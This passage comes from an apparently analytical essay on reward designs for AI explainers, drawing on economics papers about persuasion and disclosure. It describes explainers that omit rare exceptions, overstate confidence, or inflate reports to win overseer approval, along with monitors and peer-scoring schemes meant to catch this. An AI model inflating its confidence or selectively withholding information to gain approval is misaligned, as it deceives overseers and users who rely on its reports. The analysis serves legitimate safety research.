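$$F \le \frac{\mu_0(\omega)}{\mu(\omega)} \quad \text{for every state } \omega$$

The state whose probability rises by the largest factor sets the tightest limit on fit, and the persuader reaches that limit by claiming that the data were certain to occur in that state. So the further an interpretation moves the reader's beliefs, the lower its maximum fit. If the reader's prior that a rule is sound is 0.3, an interpretation that raises it to 0.5 can have a fit of at most 0.6, and one that raises it to 1 can have a fit of at most 0.3. The persuader can succeed only if the reader's default interpretation fits no better than that maximum.

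True accounts often fit badly. Suppose the bank's model decides borderline applications more or less by coin toss, whether or not its rule is otherwise sound, and the reader believes this true account by default. If the reader sees one borderline decision, the default has a fit of 0.5, so no interpretation can raise the reader's belief above 0.3/0.5, or 60%. If the reader sees two, the fit of the default drops to 0.25, and a claim with a fit of 0.3 beats it. To achieve that fit, the explainer only has to state that a sound rule was bound to produce exactly these two decisions and that an unsound rule could not have done so. The reader is then certain that the rule is sound. In practice, the explainer might output something less blatant, such as a detail of the applicants' job histories that happens to separate the approvals from the refusals.

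More examples make this worse. The true account of ten such decisions has a fit below 0.001. Schwartzstein and Sunderam prove that with enough data open to interpretation, a persuader can induce any belief that the unambiguous data don't rule out. Enough unambiguous data have the opposite effect. These results assume that the reader will entertain any interpretation, which Schwartzstein and Sunderam acknowledge is unrealistic. In the startup example, that assumption raises the investor's forecast from 80% to 99%.

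*The perils of a coherent narrative* (Ispano, 2023) assumes a stricter reader, who accepts an interpretation only if it gives the correct probability for each kind of news. The claim about the two loan decisions fails this test because it gives that pair of decisions a probability of 0.3, when the true figure is 0.25. If a single interpretation has to cover all the possible news, the reader's posteriors must average to the prior, which restores the limits of Bayesian persuasion. A reader can apply a similar test by checking an explanation against decisions that the explainer didn't choose.

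How well an interpretation fits the past matters to an explainer even if it is rewarded for accurate belief. Schwartzstein and Sunderam find that when several persuaders compete, one who wants the reader to be right often does better with a false interpretation that leads to the right belief and fits the past too well, because the true one might lose to a rival's better-fitting interpretation. Competition also tends to leave readers with their priors, since an interpretation that makes the past look inevitable gives them no reason to learn from it.

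In their online appendix, Schwartzstein and Sunderam split the effect of persuasion into two parts: what the reader would gain by replacing the default interpretation with the true one, and what the reader gains or loses by replacing the true interpretation with the persuader's. A test that compares readers with and without an explanation, such as the normalised gain of Mayne and colleagues, measures only the sum of the two parts, so a false explanation can pass if the readers' default is bad enough.

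### When omission raises the score

Even readers who believe only true things can be better off, by the developer's measure, with less of the truth. In the loan example, suppose for simplicity that a reader who knows only the income rule is right about the 95% of cases that turn on income and wrong about the 5% that turn on postcode. "It uses income" then scores 95.0%. The full account lets the reader get the postcode cases right. But if the extra detail makes the reader slip on 6% of the ordinary cases, the score is

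$$0.95 \times 0.94 + 0.05 \times 1 = 0.943$$

or 94.3%, so training on this score favours the omission.

More generally, an exception may cover a share $r$ of cases, and describing it may cause readers to slip on a share $s$ of the others. Leaving it out then scores better when $s(1-r) > r$. The slip rate must exceed 5.3% for the postcode rule, but only about 1% for an exception that covers 1% of cases. The explainer will therefore drop rarer exceptions at lower slip rates, and an auditor may care most about rare exceptions.

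A proper scoring rule doesn't fix this. Suppose the reader knows how reliable their own predictions are. After "it uses income in 95% of cases", the reader gives each prediction a probability of 95%. After the full account, the reader gives 94% in ordinary cases and is certain in postcode cases. The average squared error is 0.0475 with the short account and 0.0536 with the full one, so the short account still scores better. The convexity argument depends on the reader keeping all the old information when given more, but here the reader loses some of it while taking in the new.

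Proper scoring at least rewards an explainer for disclosing that it has left something out. A right-or-wrong score gives 95.0% to both "it uses income" and "it uses income in 95% of cases". But a reader who takes the first to cover every case will be certain of every prediction. That raises the squared error slightly, from 0.0475 to 0.05, and under the logarithmic score the penalty for a single mistake made with certainty is unlimited. The developer could also give errors on the postcode cases more weight. A weight of 1.2 would be enough for the full account to score best, but the developer must already know about the postcode rule to apply it.

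A related effect occurs even with readers who make no mistakes. *Attention Management* (Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei, 2020) models a reader for whom attention takes effort and who rationally decides how much of the available information to absorb. The sender cares only about the quality of the reader's decisions, not the effort. The paper proves that full information is always best only if there is a single issue to learn about. With several issues, the sender may do better to withhold some information so that the reader attends to the rest. Whether a rule is sound is a single issue, so the earlier result about full disclosure would still hold for a busy reader of this kind.

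*Optimal Attention Management*, a later paper by the same economists, works out what the sender should do in an example with three states. A teacher prepares a student for an exam on which each claim is true, false or uncertain, and the student scores more for answers closer to the correct one. If attention takes fairly little effort, the teacher should present some of the true or false claims as uncertain. If it takes more effort, the teacher should exaggerate by presenting some uncertain claims as if they leaned one way. The student knows that the teacher does this and still learns more than from complete and accurate notes.

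### Overstatement for readers who under-react

Suppose a reader starts at 50% and moves only halfway towards any probability the explainer states. The explainer's best estimate is a 70% probability that a rule is sound. If it states 70%, the reader ends up at 60%. If it states 90%, the reader ends up at 70%, which matches the explainer's estimate. The expected squared-error reward is −0.22 for the honest number and −0.21 for the inflated one, and no other number does better. The scoring rule is still strictly proper, but it applies to the reader's forecast rather than the number the explainer states. The same 90% would harm a reader who took it at face value, and the expected reward would then be −0.25.

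Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, tried this kind of correction on real people, using an AI's displayed confidence instead of an explanation. Each participant answered 32 questions in one of four tasks: dating paintings, recognising American cities from photographs, spotting sarcasm in Reddit comments, or guessing people's income level from census data. They marked their answer and confidence on a sliding scale, saw the AI's answer on the same scale, and could then adjust their own. The AI's answer was actually the average of earlier participants' answers, and its confidence was roughly calibrated, neither too high nor too low.

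Vodrahalli and colleagues trained small neural networks on several thousand of these responses to predict whether a person would change their answer, and by how much. People changed their answers about half the time. The researchers then searched for the way of displaying the AI's confidence that the networks predicted would make people's final answers most accurate. The search could change the displayed confidence but not the AI's recommended answer. The resulting display exaggerated the AI's confidence, so that even advice close to a toss-up appeared fairly confident.

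The researchers tested this display on 50 new American participants per task, each of whom saw either the original or the exaggerated confidence. Exaggeration improved accuracy and confidence in the right answer on nearly all the tasks. When the researchers repeated the test with British participants, exaggeration raised final accuracy by 8.5 percentage points for paintings and 1.7 for cities, or 5.2 overall. With both countries combined, the improvement in accuracy was statistically significant (p = 0.009).

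This may not generalise far. The advice was right about 90% of the paintings, while people on their own were right about 64%. When an adviser is that much better, almost anything that makes people follow it more will help. The researchers had also told the original participants that the advice was about 80% accurate. If the later participants heard the same figure, part of the gain on paintings and cities may have come from making up for a figure that was too low. Vodrahalli and colleagues point out that they didn't test experts or people who had time to adapt to the AI.

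*Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) reported the opposite result. Participants with an overconfident AI misused its advice at a rate of 41.3%, compared with 28.2% for those with a calibrated AI. Advice improved accuracy by 7.2 percentage points with the overconfident AI and by 11.9 with the calibrated one. Only about a quarter of the participants with the overconfident AI recognised its overconfidence. The two findings are compatible if exaggeration makes people rely more on both good and bad advice. Exaggeration would then help people who rely too little on a good adviser, and harm people who already rely on it enough.

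There may also be ways to get the benefit without false numbers. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) prove in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* that in some situations, even a rational person can't make the best decisions from ordinary calibrated confidence values. They propose calibrating the AI separately for different levels of the person's own confidence. A displayed 70% must then be right 70% of the time both for people who were already sure of their answer and for people who were not. *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025) tested this on 703 people playing an online card game, and the adjustment improved their decisions.

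*Are You Really Sure?* (2024) addresses the reader's side of the problem by calibrating people's confidence in their own answers. With AI advice, the calibrated group did better than they had alone and better than the AI alone, which was right 75% of the time. A group without calibration did not outperform the AI. However, the improvement from seeing the advice was not significantly larger in the calibrated group, possibly because calibration had already improved their first answers.

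### Whether helpful inaccuracy is deception

When an explainer is rewarded for the accuracy of its readers' beliefs, the reward favors whatever sentences give a particular kind of reader accurate beliefs, and for some readers those sentences are selective, incomplete or false. The earlier test for persuasion, a higher score with no gain in the accuracy of statements or beliefs, misses these cases because the reader's beliefs do become more accurate.

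*Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2019) distinguishes lying from deception. A lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false, given the accepted meaning of the words. A message is deceptive if another available message would have left the listener's beliefs closer to the truth. A seller's inflated claims are therefore lies, but they don't deceive buyers who expect the exaggeration and correct for it.

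Under these definitions, stating 90% to the reader who moves only halfway is a lie but not deceptive, since it produces exactly the right belief. Stating 70% is honest but counts as deceptive, because a message with a better effect was available. Few people would accuse an explainer of deception for giving its actual estimate, so the definition is too strict about honest statements, and too lenient about false ones, to be a good standard for explainers.

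It also leaves open which beliefs matter. A busy reader may make better predictions after reading "it uses income" than after reading the full account. A developer who scores only those predictions is in effect treating the reader's beliefs about postcodes as unimportant.

An explanation can be legitimate even if it is partly false. Sullivan (2024) argues in *SIDEs* that explanations of AI models can use idealisations, the deliberate distortions that scientists routinely use, but concludes that leading methods, including those that rank input features by importance, don't currently qualify. Explanations can also deceive without anyone intending it. Tekkesinoglu (2026), in *When Explanations Deceive*, traces misleading explanations partly to technical limitations, readers' cognitive biases and organisations' priorities. An explainer model that learned to overstate because overstatement scored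 well would be an example of unintended deception.

One way to distinguish simplification from deception is to consider whether an explanation still helps once the reader knows how it is inaccurate. A physics student who knows that a problem ignores friction can still learn from it, and someone who knows that the explanation "it uses income" leaves out rare exceptions can still use it to predict most decisions. But a reader who learns that "90%" stands for 70% will move halfway from 50% to 70% and end up at 60%, as if the explainer had stated 70%. The inflated number helps only while the reader doesn't know it is inflated, which is a good reason to call it deception. Vodrahalli and colleagues accept that the AI in their experiments can mislead its users, and they do not propose their method for practical use.

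## Reward designs with a proof that truthful explanation pays

Developers choose an explainer's reward and the conditions for earning it, though they can't do much about readers' habits. Several designs come with a proof that an informed party does best by telling the truth, or at least by disclosing what it knows. Most of the proofs were written with human experts, sellers or lobbyists in mind, and each depends on an assumption that could easily fail for a trained explainer.

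### Choosing the test questions

In the loan example, "it uses income" scored 95.0% and the full account 94.3%, because only 5% of the test applications turned on postcode. The developer can change this by choosing the test. If half the questions come from postcode cases, a reader of the short account gets all of those wrong and scores 50%. A reader of the full account still slips on 6% of the ordinary cases, and scores

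$$0.5 \times 0.94 + 0.5 \times 1 = 0.97$$

or 97%. The full account already scores better once postcode cases make up more than 5.7% of the questions, so even a slight tilt reverses the ranking on average. The bigger tilt helps because training works from small samples. A batch of 20 ordinary applications has a 36% chance of containing no postcode case at all, and the short account then looks better. With half the questions from postcode cases, that chance is about one in a million.

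The explainer shouldn't choose which questions to add, since it would gain by avoiding questions about whatever it left out. A reader who has just read "it uses income" has no reason to ask about postcodes. An auditor who only suspects that postcodes matter can find suitable questions without knowing the rule, by taking real applications, changing only the postcode, and keeping those where the decision changes.

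An auditor with no suspicions can run the target model on a large pool of applications, ask readers of the current explanation to predict the decisions, and draw extra questions from the cases those readers get wrong. This method finds only exceptions that occur in the pool. If a rule affects one application in 100,000, a pool of 10,000 has about a 90% chance of containing no application it affects.

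A tilted test also rewards a new kind of false statement. Postcode decides half the test cases, so if readers can't tell which cases those are, an explainer can improve their forecasts by saying that postcode decides half of all loans. The developer can remove this incentive by telling readers how the questions were drawn, so that they adjust their forecasts themselves. No similar fix exists for a feature that nobody thought to test and that the pool doesn't contain.

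### Paying for reasons

Scoring the reader's answer to a single question gives an explainer no incentive to supply reasons. Srinivasan, Karger and colleagues (2025), in *Tell Me Why*, designed a "deliberation mechanism" that does pay for reasons. Experts arrive one at a time to advise a supervisor on a yes-or-no question, such as whether a target model's rule is sound. Each expert sees all the earlier reports, then submits a probability and, if they think it worth the effort, a written reason. The supervisor then states an updated probability. When the truth comes out, each expert receives

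$$\ln q_{\text{after}} - \ln q_{\text{before}}$$

where $q$ is the probability that the supervisor gave to the true answer, before and after that expert's report. The supervisor also earns a logarithmic score, so honest forecasts pay best for both.

Reasons matter in this model because the experts' information overlaps. For example, the supervisor might start at 30%, and each of two explainers might have a test result that would, on its own, raise the probability of soundness to 50%. If they ran the same test, the right probability after both reports is still 50%, but if the tests were independent, it is 70%. The second explainer can't tell which is right if the first reports only "50%", but it can if the first also names the test. Srinivasan and colleagues work out the gain for a general case. If three experts each hold one unit of evidence and any two of them share half of it, their probabilities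 alone are worth 1.5 units to the supervisor, while the total with reasons can approach 2.

The first explainer, which believes 50%, earns 0.51 if the rule turns out sound and loses 0.34 if it doesn't, for an expected payment of 0.087. If it exaggerated to 70%, it would gain or lose 0.85 with equal probability, for an expected payment of zero, so it reports 50%. But if writing a reason reduces its payment by 0.02, perhaps because the developer penalises length, the explainer does better to leave the reason out. The supervisor would move to 50% either way, so the explainer can expect 0.087 for the number alone and only 0.067 if it adds a reason. Every explainer then leaves out its reasons, and the supervisor ends up less accurate because later explainers can't tell what is new.

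To prevent this, the supervisor must promise in advance to ignore any number that comes without a reason. A bare number then earns nothing, and the report with reasons still earns 0.067. If reasons cost more than the expected payment, the developer can scale up the payments.

The promise is hard to keep because a bare 50% from a well-informed explainer is still good evidence, and a reader model trained for accuracy would learn to use it. The developer would be safer enforcing the rule in software, by giving no reward to a text without a reason. The software then needs a test for what counts as a reason, and an explainer could learn to pass a crude test with filler.

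A more serious weakness is that the reward in the main proof doesn't favor true reasons over false ones. Reporting an honest probability is strictly best, but any reason consistent with that probability earns the same. Srinivasan and colleagues suggest also paying each explainer for the supervisor's later accuracy. Suppose the first explainer names a test it never ran, and the second has repeated the test the first really ran. The second treats its own result as new evidence, and the supervisor moves to 70% when 50% is right. The supervisor's expected loss is 0.087, and the extra payment makes the first explainer share it. But this doesn't deter a lone explainer, which has no successors, and even in a group, a false reason goes unpenalized if nobody else knows anything that overlaps with it.

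The mechanism also needs somebody to establish the truth eventually. For cases where nobody can, the paper outlines a version that stops at random after any report and uses the final belief in place of the truth. It argues that an expert is unlikely to mislead the process for long, because later experts can correct the record. That seems less reassuring when several explainers are trained in the same way. If they all name income and miss postcode, the final belief will contain the mistake, and each explainer will be rewarded for moving the reader towards it. Nobody had tested either version when the paper appeared.

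### Evidence the reader can check

If an explainer can withhold facts but can't misstate them, a sceptical reader can often make the explainer reveal everything, even when the explainer's only reward is the reader's good opinion. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved this for a salesman whose reports can be as vague as he likes but not false, and whose commission rises with the quantity a buyer orders. Milgrom credited Sanford Grossman with essentially the same argument.

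Suppose an explainer has a certificate showing the target model's score on a reliability test, from 1 to 5, with all scores equally likely. It can show or withhold the certificate, and it earns more when the reader's estimate of the score is higher. If every explainer withheld the certificate, the reader would estimate 3, so explainers with a 4 or a 5 would gain by showing theirs. Silence would then mean a score of 3 or less, which averages 2, so explainers with a 3 would show theirs. That leaves 1 and 2, which average 1.5, so explainers with a 2 would also show theirs. In the end, silence can only mean 1, and the reader knows every score. Economists call this *unravelling*. Explainers don't gain by being vague either, because the reader assumes the worst score consistent with the report.

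This is a much better outcome than the 60% approval rate in the persuasion example, and it needs neither a scoring rule nor an explainer committed to its policy. But the reader has to know that the explainer is holding something back. Milgrom points out that his model in effect lets the buyer verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". If half of all explainers have no certificate to show, silence might be innocent. Explainers with a 1 or a 2 can then hide among the uninformed, and the reader's estimate after silence settles at

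$$\frac{0.5 \times 3 + 0.2 \times 1.5}{0.7} \approx 2.6$$

An explainer with a result of 3 still does better to show it, but those with lower results do better to stay silent, so unravelling stops at 3 and the reader overrates the worst models. In Arieli and Stewart's model, the explainer runs several tests in private and shows only a pass, which also takes advantage of the reader's inability to see withheld results.

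Limited attention also prevents full disclosure. Milgrom considers a buyer who can take in only $k$ facts out of a larger number, and finds an equilibrium in which the salesman always reports the $k$ most favourable. A reader who can absorb three test results out of ten therefore sees the best three. This reader allows for the selection and infers that the other seven are no better than the worst one shown, but never learns what they were. A trusting reader does even worse, because if silence leaves their estimate at 3, explainers with a 1 or a 2 say nothing.

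Almost nothing about a language model's inner workings can be checked the way a certificate can. The best candidates are facts about its behaviour. If an explainer presents two loan applications that differ only in postcode and states that the bank's model approves one and refuses the other, anyone with access to the model can rerun them, but they can't test a claim about what the model "considers" this way.

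Even when the facts can be checked, the reader has no list of everything the explainer has found. A developer could supply part of that list by making every explainer fill in a fixed form, with a line for each factor, such as postcode or age, and cases that can be rerun for each. The reader could then see any blank line and treat it with suspicion. But the form would again cover only the factors somebody had thought to include.

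### Rival explainers

Another approach is to add a second explainer that gains from revealing what the first one hides. In the approval example, the message "sound" left readers exactly 50% confident that the rule was sound, and willing to approve it. A rival that earns 1 whenever a reader rejects can release a little more information, which moves most of these readers to 49% and a few to certainty that the rule is sound. Readers at 49% reject, so about 98% of the approvals turn into rejections. The first explainer can then regain most of the approvals by releasing information that moves the readers at 49% either down to 0 or back up to 50%. At every belief short of certainty, one of the two explainers gains by saying more, so the process can stop only when readers know the truth. Approval then falls from 60% to 30%, the share of rules that are sound.

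Gentzkow and Kamenica (2017), in *Competition in Persuasion*, show that competition between senders can increase or reduce disclosure in general. They also prove that, under one condition, competing senders never reveal less than they would by colluding to maximise their total payoff, whatever their preferences. The condition is that each sender, whatever the others disclose, can on its own add exactly the information needed to reach any more informative outcome that the group could have produced. If an equilibrium revealed less under this condition, at least one sender would prefer the collusive outcome and could bring it about by disclosing more.

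The guarantee is limited because it depends on what the senders would do if they colluded. Two explainers that both earn 1 for approval would collude on the 60% policy, and neither gains by departing from it, so adding a second explainer with the same reward doesn't help. The gain in the example came from giving the rival the opposite interest.

The condition on what each sender can add is also demanding. The rival has to be able to say which particular "sound" verdicts are false, so it must be able to correlate its information with the first explainer's. *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2016) gives senders this freedom. They see their results in private and send verifiable messages about them, and more competition again tends to reveal more. The effect of competition is less clear if each sender has to run its own independent experiment.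 *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (2020) shows that there is always an equilibrium in which senders with directly opposed interests all reveal everything. But this equilibrium is easy to sustain, because once one sender has revealed everything, nothing the other does can matter. The result leaves open whether two explainers in training would reach that equilibrium.

*Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (2020) models rival senders who each disclose information only about the quality of their own proposal, as vendors might when explaining their own models. Each sender discloses more as the number of senders grows, but full disclosure occurs only in the limit of infinitely many senders.

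*Competition in Persuasion An Experiment* (2021) found in a laboratory that two senders together revealed more information than one sender alone, and that receivers earned more as a result. The two senders still did not reveal everything, although the theory predicted they would.

Two explainers built from the same language model are likely to have the same blind spots, which is probably the argument's weakest point when applied to AI. A rival can expose the postcode rule only if it can find the rule. Experiments with trained debaters and verifiers provide some evidence of how often that happens.

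### Simple disclosure rules

Readers can account for a disclosure policy only if they know it, and a persuader's best policy may be hard to describe. *Explainable Information Design* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies senders who may use only simple rules. If the unknown fact is a number, such as a model's reliability, the sender must divide the scale into consecutive intervals and attach one label to each.

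In one of their examples, a school turns marks between 0 and 100, all equally likely, into letter grades. A good employer hires students whose expected mark is at least 80, and a second employer takes those with at least 40. The school earns 1 for a placement with the first and 0.9 for one with the second. Its best policy is to give an A to both marks above 77.5 and marks below 2.5, and a B to everyone else. The expected mark is then 80 for an A and 40 for a B, and the school earns 0.925. No school would publish such a rule, but if each grade must cover a single range of marks, the school can give an A to marks of 80 and above and a B to the rest. This earns 0.92, only slightly less.

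The loss can be much larger than that. Chen and colleagues prove that the best interval policy always earns at least half as much as the best unrestricted policy with the same number of labels, and that no better guarantee holds in general. When all values are equally likely, they raise the guarantee to two thirds in some cases. *No Extra Signals Needed* (Bacchiocchi, Cesari and Colomboni, 2026) settles the remaining cases, so the exact guarantee is now known to be one half with two labels and two thirds with three or more.

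The two-label case shows where the half comes from. For either label in the unrestricted policy, the longest interval centred on the label's average value runs to one end of the scale and covers at least as many cases as the label did. A policy that splits the scale into this interval and the remainder therefore gives the sender at least as much as that label did. One of the two labels provides at least half of the sender's total, so the sender can keep at least half by choosing the interval for that label.

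These figures, though, measure the sender's payoff, which is the wrong thing to protect when the explainer is rewarded for approval. Suppose a target model's reliability is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 1, and the reader approves the model if its expected reliability is at least 0.7. The explainer's best policy is to label every model above 0.4 "reliable", because the average reliability of those models is exactly 0.7. It then wins approval 60% of the time. This policy is already a simple interval rule, so restricting the explainer to intervals would not change the result.

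The restriction does make the policy easier to state and audit. A reader who learns that "reliable" means "above 0.4" knows how to interpret the word. If the explainer is rewarded for accuracy, the restriction also doesn't increase error, at least in this example. With three labels and a squared-error reward, the best policy divides the scale into equal thirds, which leaves an expected error of 0.009. The slightly biased explainer in the cheap-talk example also used three intervals, but they were of unequal length and left an error of 0.016.

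One number probably can't describe what matters about a target model. For $m$ numbers, Chen and colleagues consider rules that divide the space into convex regions, which have no dents or holes. The guarantee falls to $1/(m+1)$ of the sender's best payoff, or a tenth for nine numbers. If the regions have to be boxes, like the branches of a simple decision tree, the guarantee shrinks exponentially as $m$ grows. Finding the best simple policy is NP-hard even for one number, but a fast algorithm can find one that reaches the one-half guarantee for a broad class of payoffs.

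### When the developer doesn't know what the explainer wants

The designs so far assume the developer knows what the explainer is trying to maximise, but training may produce a model with tendencies nobody chose. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, treat an AI agent's preferences and abilities as unknown and ask which rewards would still lead it to report honestly and act as the designer wants. They use "preferences" loosely, to describe consistent behaviour.

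One of their designs, peer scoring, uses what agents believe about each other. Suppose two explainers come from related training runs, and each is either neutral or biased towards flattering accounts of the target. A biased explainer assigns an 80% probability to the other being biased too, while a neutral one assigns 40%. The developer asks each explainer which kind it is, uses the probability that matches its answer as a forecast, and scores that forecast against the other's answer by squared error. If the other answers truthfully, a biased explainer loses 0.16 on average by reporting its bias and 0.32, or 0.16 more, by claiming to be neutral. If being taken for neutral is worth 1 to the explainer, multiplying the scores by anything above $1/0.16 = 6.25$ makes a truthful answer the better choice. The developer can then add a second reward that cancels the bias.

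Bergemann and colleagues prove that this works for any outcome the agents can produce, as long as agents with different characteristics always have different beliefs about the others. The method needs rewards with no upper limit, which seems reasonable when they cost no money. The multiplier would have to exceed 10,000 if the two forecasts were 80% and 79%, and no multiplier would be enough if they were equal. The developer must also know which forecast goes with which kind of explainer. Honesty is each explainer's best strategy only if the other is honest, so the proof doesn't rule out another equilibrium in which both lie. The paper presents the result as a benchmark and acknowledges that current AI systems may not have sophisticated beliefs about each other.

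A second design uses a weak monitor, which doesn't know the truth about the task but can observe the stronger agent's bias, for example by reading its written reasoning. To see why that can be enough, take the explainer that wants the reader to overestimate the target's reliability $\omega$ by 0.05. Suppose the reader adopts whatever number $a$ the explainer states. If the monitor charges the explainer 0.1 for each unit of stated reliability, the explainer maximises

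$$-(a - \omega - 0.05)^2 - 0.1a$$

which is highest at $a = \omega$. The monitor never needed to know $\omega$. It needed only the bias, and if it misjudges the bias by 0.02, the stated number will be off by 0.02.

The monitor may also be biased and choose the wrong penalty on purpose. Bergemann and colleagues show how to build a menu of rewards so that the monitor's best choice is always one that makes the stronger agent take the human's preferred action, whatever bias either has. I would worry about the assumption that the monitor sees the explainer's bias clearly, since seeing it is close to the problem that explainers are supposed to solve.

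The paper also uses the word "interpretability", by which it means how certain the designer is about an agent's bias, not explanations of how a model works. A true account of the model's workings could increase that certainty, but so could a long record of its behaviour. In the paper's example, the human limits a biased agent by capping its actions, and when the average bias is large enough, greater certainty about the bias makes the human slightly worse off. This is because the cap already prevents the worst outcomes when the bias is high, while an agent that happens to have little bias can make good use of the freedom that remains.

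### A stake in the reader's decision

Proper scoring rules favour disclosure only if the explainer is rewarded for accuracy alone. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (Lovén, Do and colleagues, 2026) shows that a small added incentive is enough to break this. In its model, an AI agent states how confident it is that an action will succeed, and an overseer approves the action if the stated confidence $r$ is high enough. The agent's reward combines a squared-error score for its confidence, with weight $w_C$, and a payoff from approved actions, with weight $w_A$. For an explainer, the action would be the reader's decision to adopt the target model.

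Suppose the true probability is $p = 0.6$ and the overseer approves at 0.8 or above. Taking the payoff from an approved action as 1, the agent inflates its confidence to 0.8 whenever

$$w_A > w_C\,(0.8 - 0.6)^2 = 0.04\,w_C$$

so a stake worth a twenty-fifth of the accuracy weight is enough. An agent whose true confidence is 0.79 inflates for a stake of one ten-thousandth. However heavily the developer weights accuracy, there are always cases close enough to the threshold for a small lie to pay.

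The agent still overstates its confidence if the overseer responds gradually. When the chance of approval equals the stated confidence, the best report is $p + w_A/(2w_C)$, provided that this doesn't exceed 1. If the stake $w_A$ is a tenth of the accuracy weight $w_C$, the agent overstates by 0.05. The same bias left the cheap-talk explainer with only three usable words.

The trilemma in the paper's title follows from the threshold case. When some tasks are too uncertain to deserve approval, no agent can always choose the most useful action, always state its true confidence and always get approval. It can do any two if it has safer actions to fall back on. Lovén and colleagues tested the predicted inflation in 540 configurations of an experiment that generated several answers and kept the one with the highest combined reward. All five of their hypotheses held, and they replicated the results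 on two more families of open-weight models. Selecting answers this way is a mild form of optimisation, and the experiment didn't involve explanations.

An overseer who expects the inflation can still make good decisions. If the stake is 0.04 of the accuracy weight and only actions with a true probability of at least 0.5 deserve approval, the overseer should set the threshold at $0.5 + \sqrt{0.04} = 0.7$. Agents with a true confidence between 0.5 and 0.7 then all state 0.7, while those below 0.5 would lose more from the inaccuracy than they would gain from approval. The overseer approves exactly the right actions, so a developer who checked only the decisions would miss the inflated reports. Once the stake exceeds a quarter of the accuracy weight, no threshold separates the good actions from the bad, because even agents below 0.5 will claim certainty.

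Detecting the inflation from the record takes many cases, and the number needed grows with the inverse square of the overstatement. By the bound in the paper's proof, about 2,400 cases are enough to detect an overstatement of 0.05 with a 5% chance of error either way.

Lovén and colleagues propose two remedies. One is to use outside enforcement to hold the agent to truthful reports and give the uncertain tasks to a competent person or a stronger system. The other is to have a separate critic state the confidence, and to reward the critic only for accuracy. For explanations, a developer could reward one model partly for readability or approval of the text it writes, and have another model state how likely the text's claims are to be true. The critic must have the same information as the model it reports on, and even small errors matter because the share of bad cases that go undetected grows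 in proportion to the critic's error. The developer also has to keep reader approval out of both the critic's reward and the choice between versions of the critic.

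## Training experiments that reward a machine reader's predictions

Rewarding an explainer for its reader's predictions requires far more predictions than people can supply. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) acted as the readers themselves to check their results in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, and they needed 1,800 responses to cover less than 1% of the data. Developers therefore use a language model, called the *simulator*, as the reader and reward the explainer when the simulator correctly predicts the target model's output.

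### Early attempts

Hase and colleagues studied models that answered commonsense questions or judged whether one sentence follows from another. They found that explanations usually leak the label, meaning that they give away the answer. Even explanations written by people did so about 85% of the time on the commonsense questions and 97% on the sentence pairs.

Their remedy was to score leaking and non-leaking explanations separately. An explanation counts as leaking if the simulator can guess the output from the explanation alone, without seeing the input. Write $a_i$ for whether the simulator is right about example $i$ with both input and explanation (1 or 0), and $b_i$ for whether it is right with the input only. Leakage-adjusted simulatability is

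$$\text{LAS} = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{\text{leaking}}(a_i - b_i) + \frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{\text{non-leaking}}(a_i - b_i)\right]$$

where $n_1$ and $n_0$ are the sizes of the two groups. Suppose 900 of 1,000 explanations of loan decisions leak and raise the simulator's accuracy from 80% to 100%, while the other 100 mislead it and lower its accuracy from 80% to 60%. The plain average gain is 16 points, but the LAS score is 0. Real models show the same pattern. With one model's explanations of the sentence pairs, the simulator was right 93.7% of the time, yet the LAS score was −15.8 points, because the explanations that didn't leak tended to mislead.

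Hase and colleagues then trained the target model and the simulator together. They rewarded an explanation more when the simulator could predict the target's output from the input and explanation, and less when it could do so from the explanation alone. They tried two training methods. Reinforcement learning was unstable. For the more stable method, they report four changes in LAS, of which only one was statistically significant, a rise from −15.8 to −10.1. The score was still negative, so on this measure those explanations hurt the simulator's predictions more than they helped.

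*Learning to Scaffold* (Fernandes, Treviso and colleagues, 2022) avoided leakage by removing the explanations before the test. Its explainer highlights words in film reviews. A student model trains on a small set of the target's verdicts, also learning to reproduce the highlights, and then predicts the target's verdicts on new reviews without highlights. The explainer is adjusted according to how well the student does. After training on 500 reviews, students taught this way matched the target 91.5% of the time, compared with 81.7% for students without explanations and 84.8% for students taught with the best of five standard highlighting methods. With 2,000 reviews, the figures were 92.8% for this method and 91.5% for the best standard one. The highlights clearly help a student learn, but they could do so by marking words that are useful for judging reviews, whether or not the target relied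 on those words.

OpenAI applied simulation to single neurons in 2023. GPT-4 described what makes a neuron in the older GPT-2 respond, a simulator used the description to predict the neuron's activity on a piece of text, and the score was how closely the prediction matched the real activity. The later rewards for reconstructing whole activations are similar to that score. Peter Hase has since extended the leakage work to reasoning models, where the simulator must predict the answer to a different question. Work on image classifiers still uses the scaffolding idea, in which a reader learns alongside the explainer.

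### What explanations achieve without training

Any gain from training has to be compared with what untrained models already achieve. The gains that Mayne and colleagues measured were 11% to 37% of the gap to perfect prediction, or 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points of accuracy. The benefit varied a lot by subject in their tests, and was 6% for moral dilemmas and 43% for diabetes diagnoses. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, ran a similar before-and-after test with people as well as model judges.

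Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer. If an explanation carries knowledge that only the target has, the substitute should do worse. The substitutes did do worse for all five model families, but by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the GPT-5 family, for example, the models' own explanations closed 35.9% of the gap and the substitutes closed 31.7%. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves, which seems reasonable because the difference is consistent across families. But about nine tenths of the benefit came from things another model could have written, such as the usual reasons for giving that answer, and training that rewards prediction would reward those too.

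Training has plenty of room to improve on this. Qwen3-32B's explanations closed 35.6% of the gap, while a predictor that knew the model's most likely answer to every question would close 77.8%. Some of the shortfall is unavoidable because models don't always give the same answer to the same question.

### Explaining a separate model

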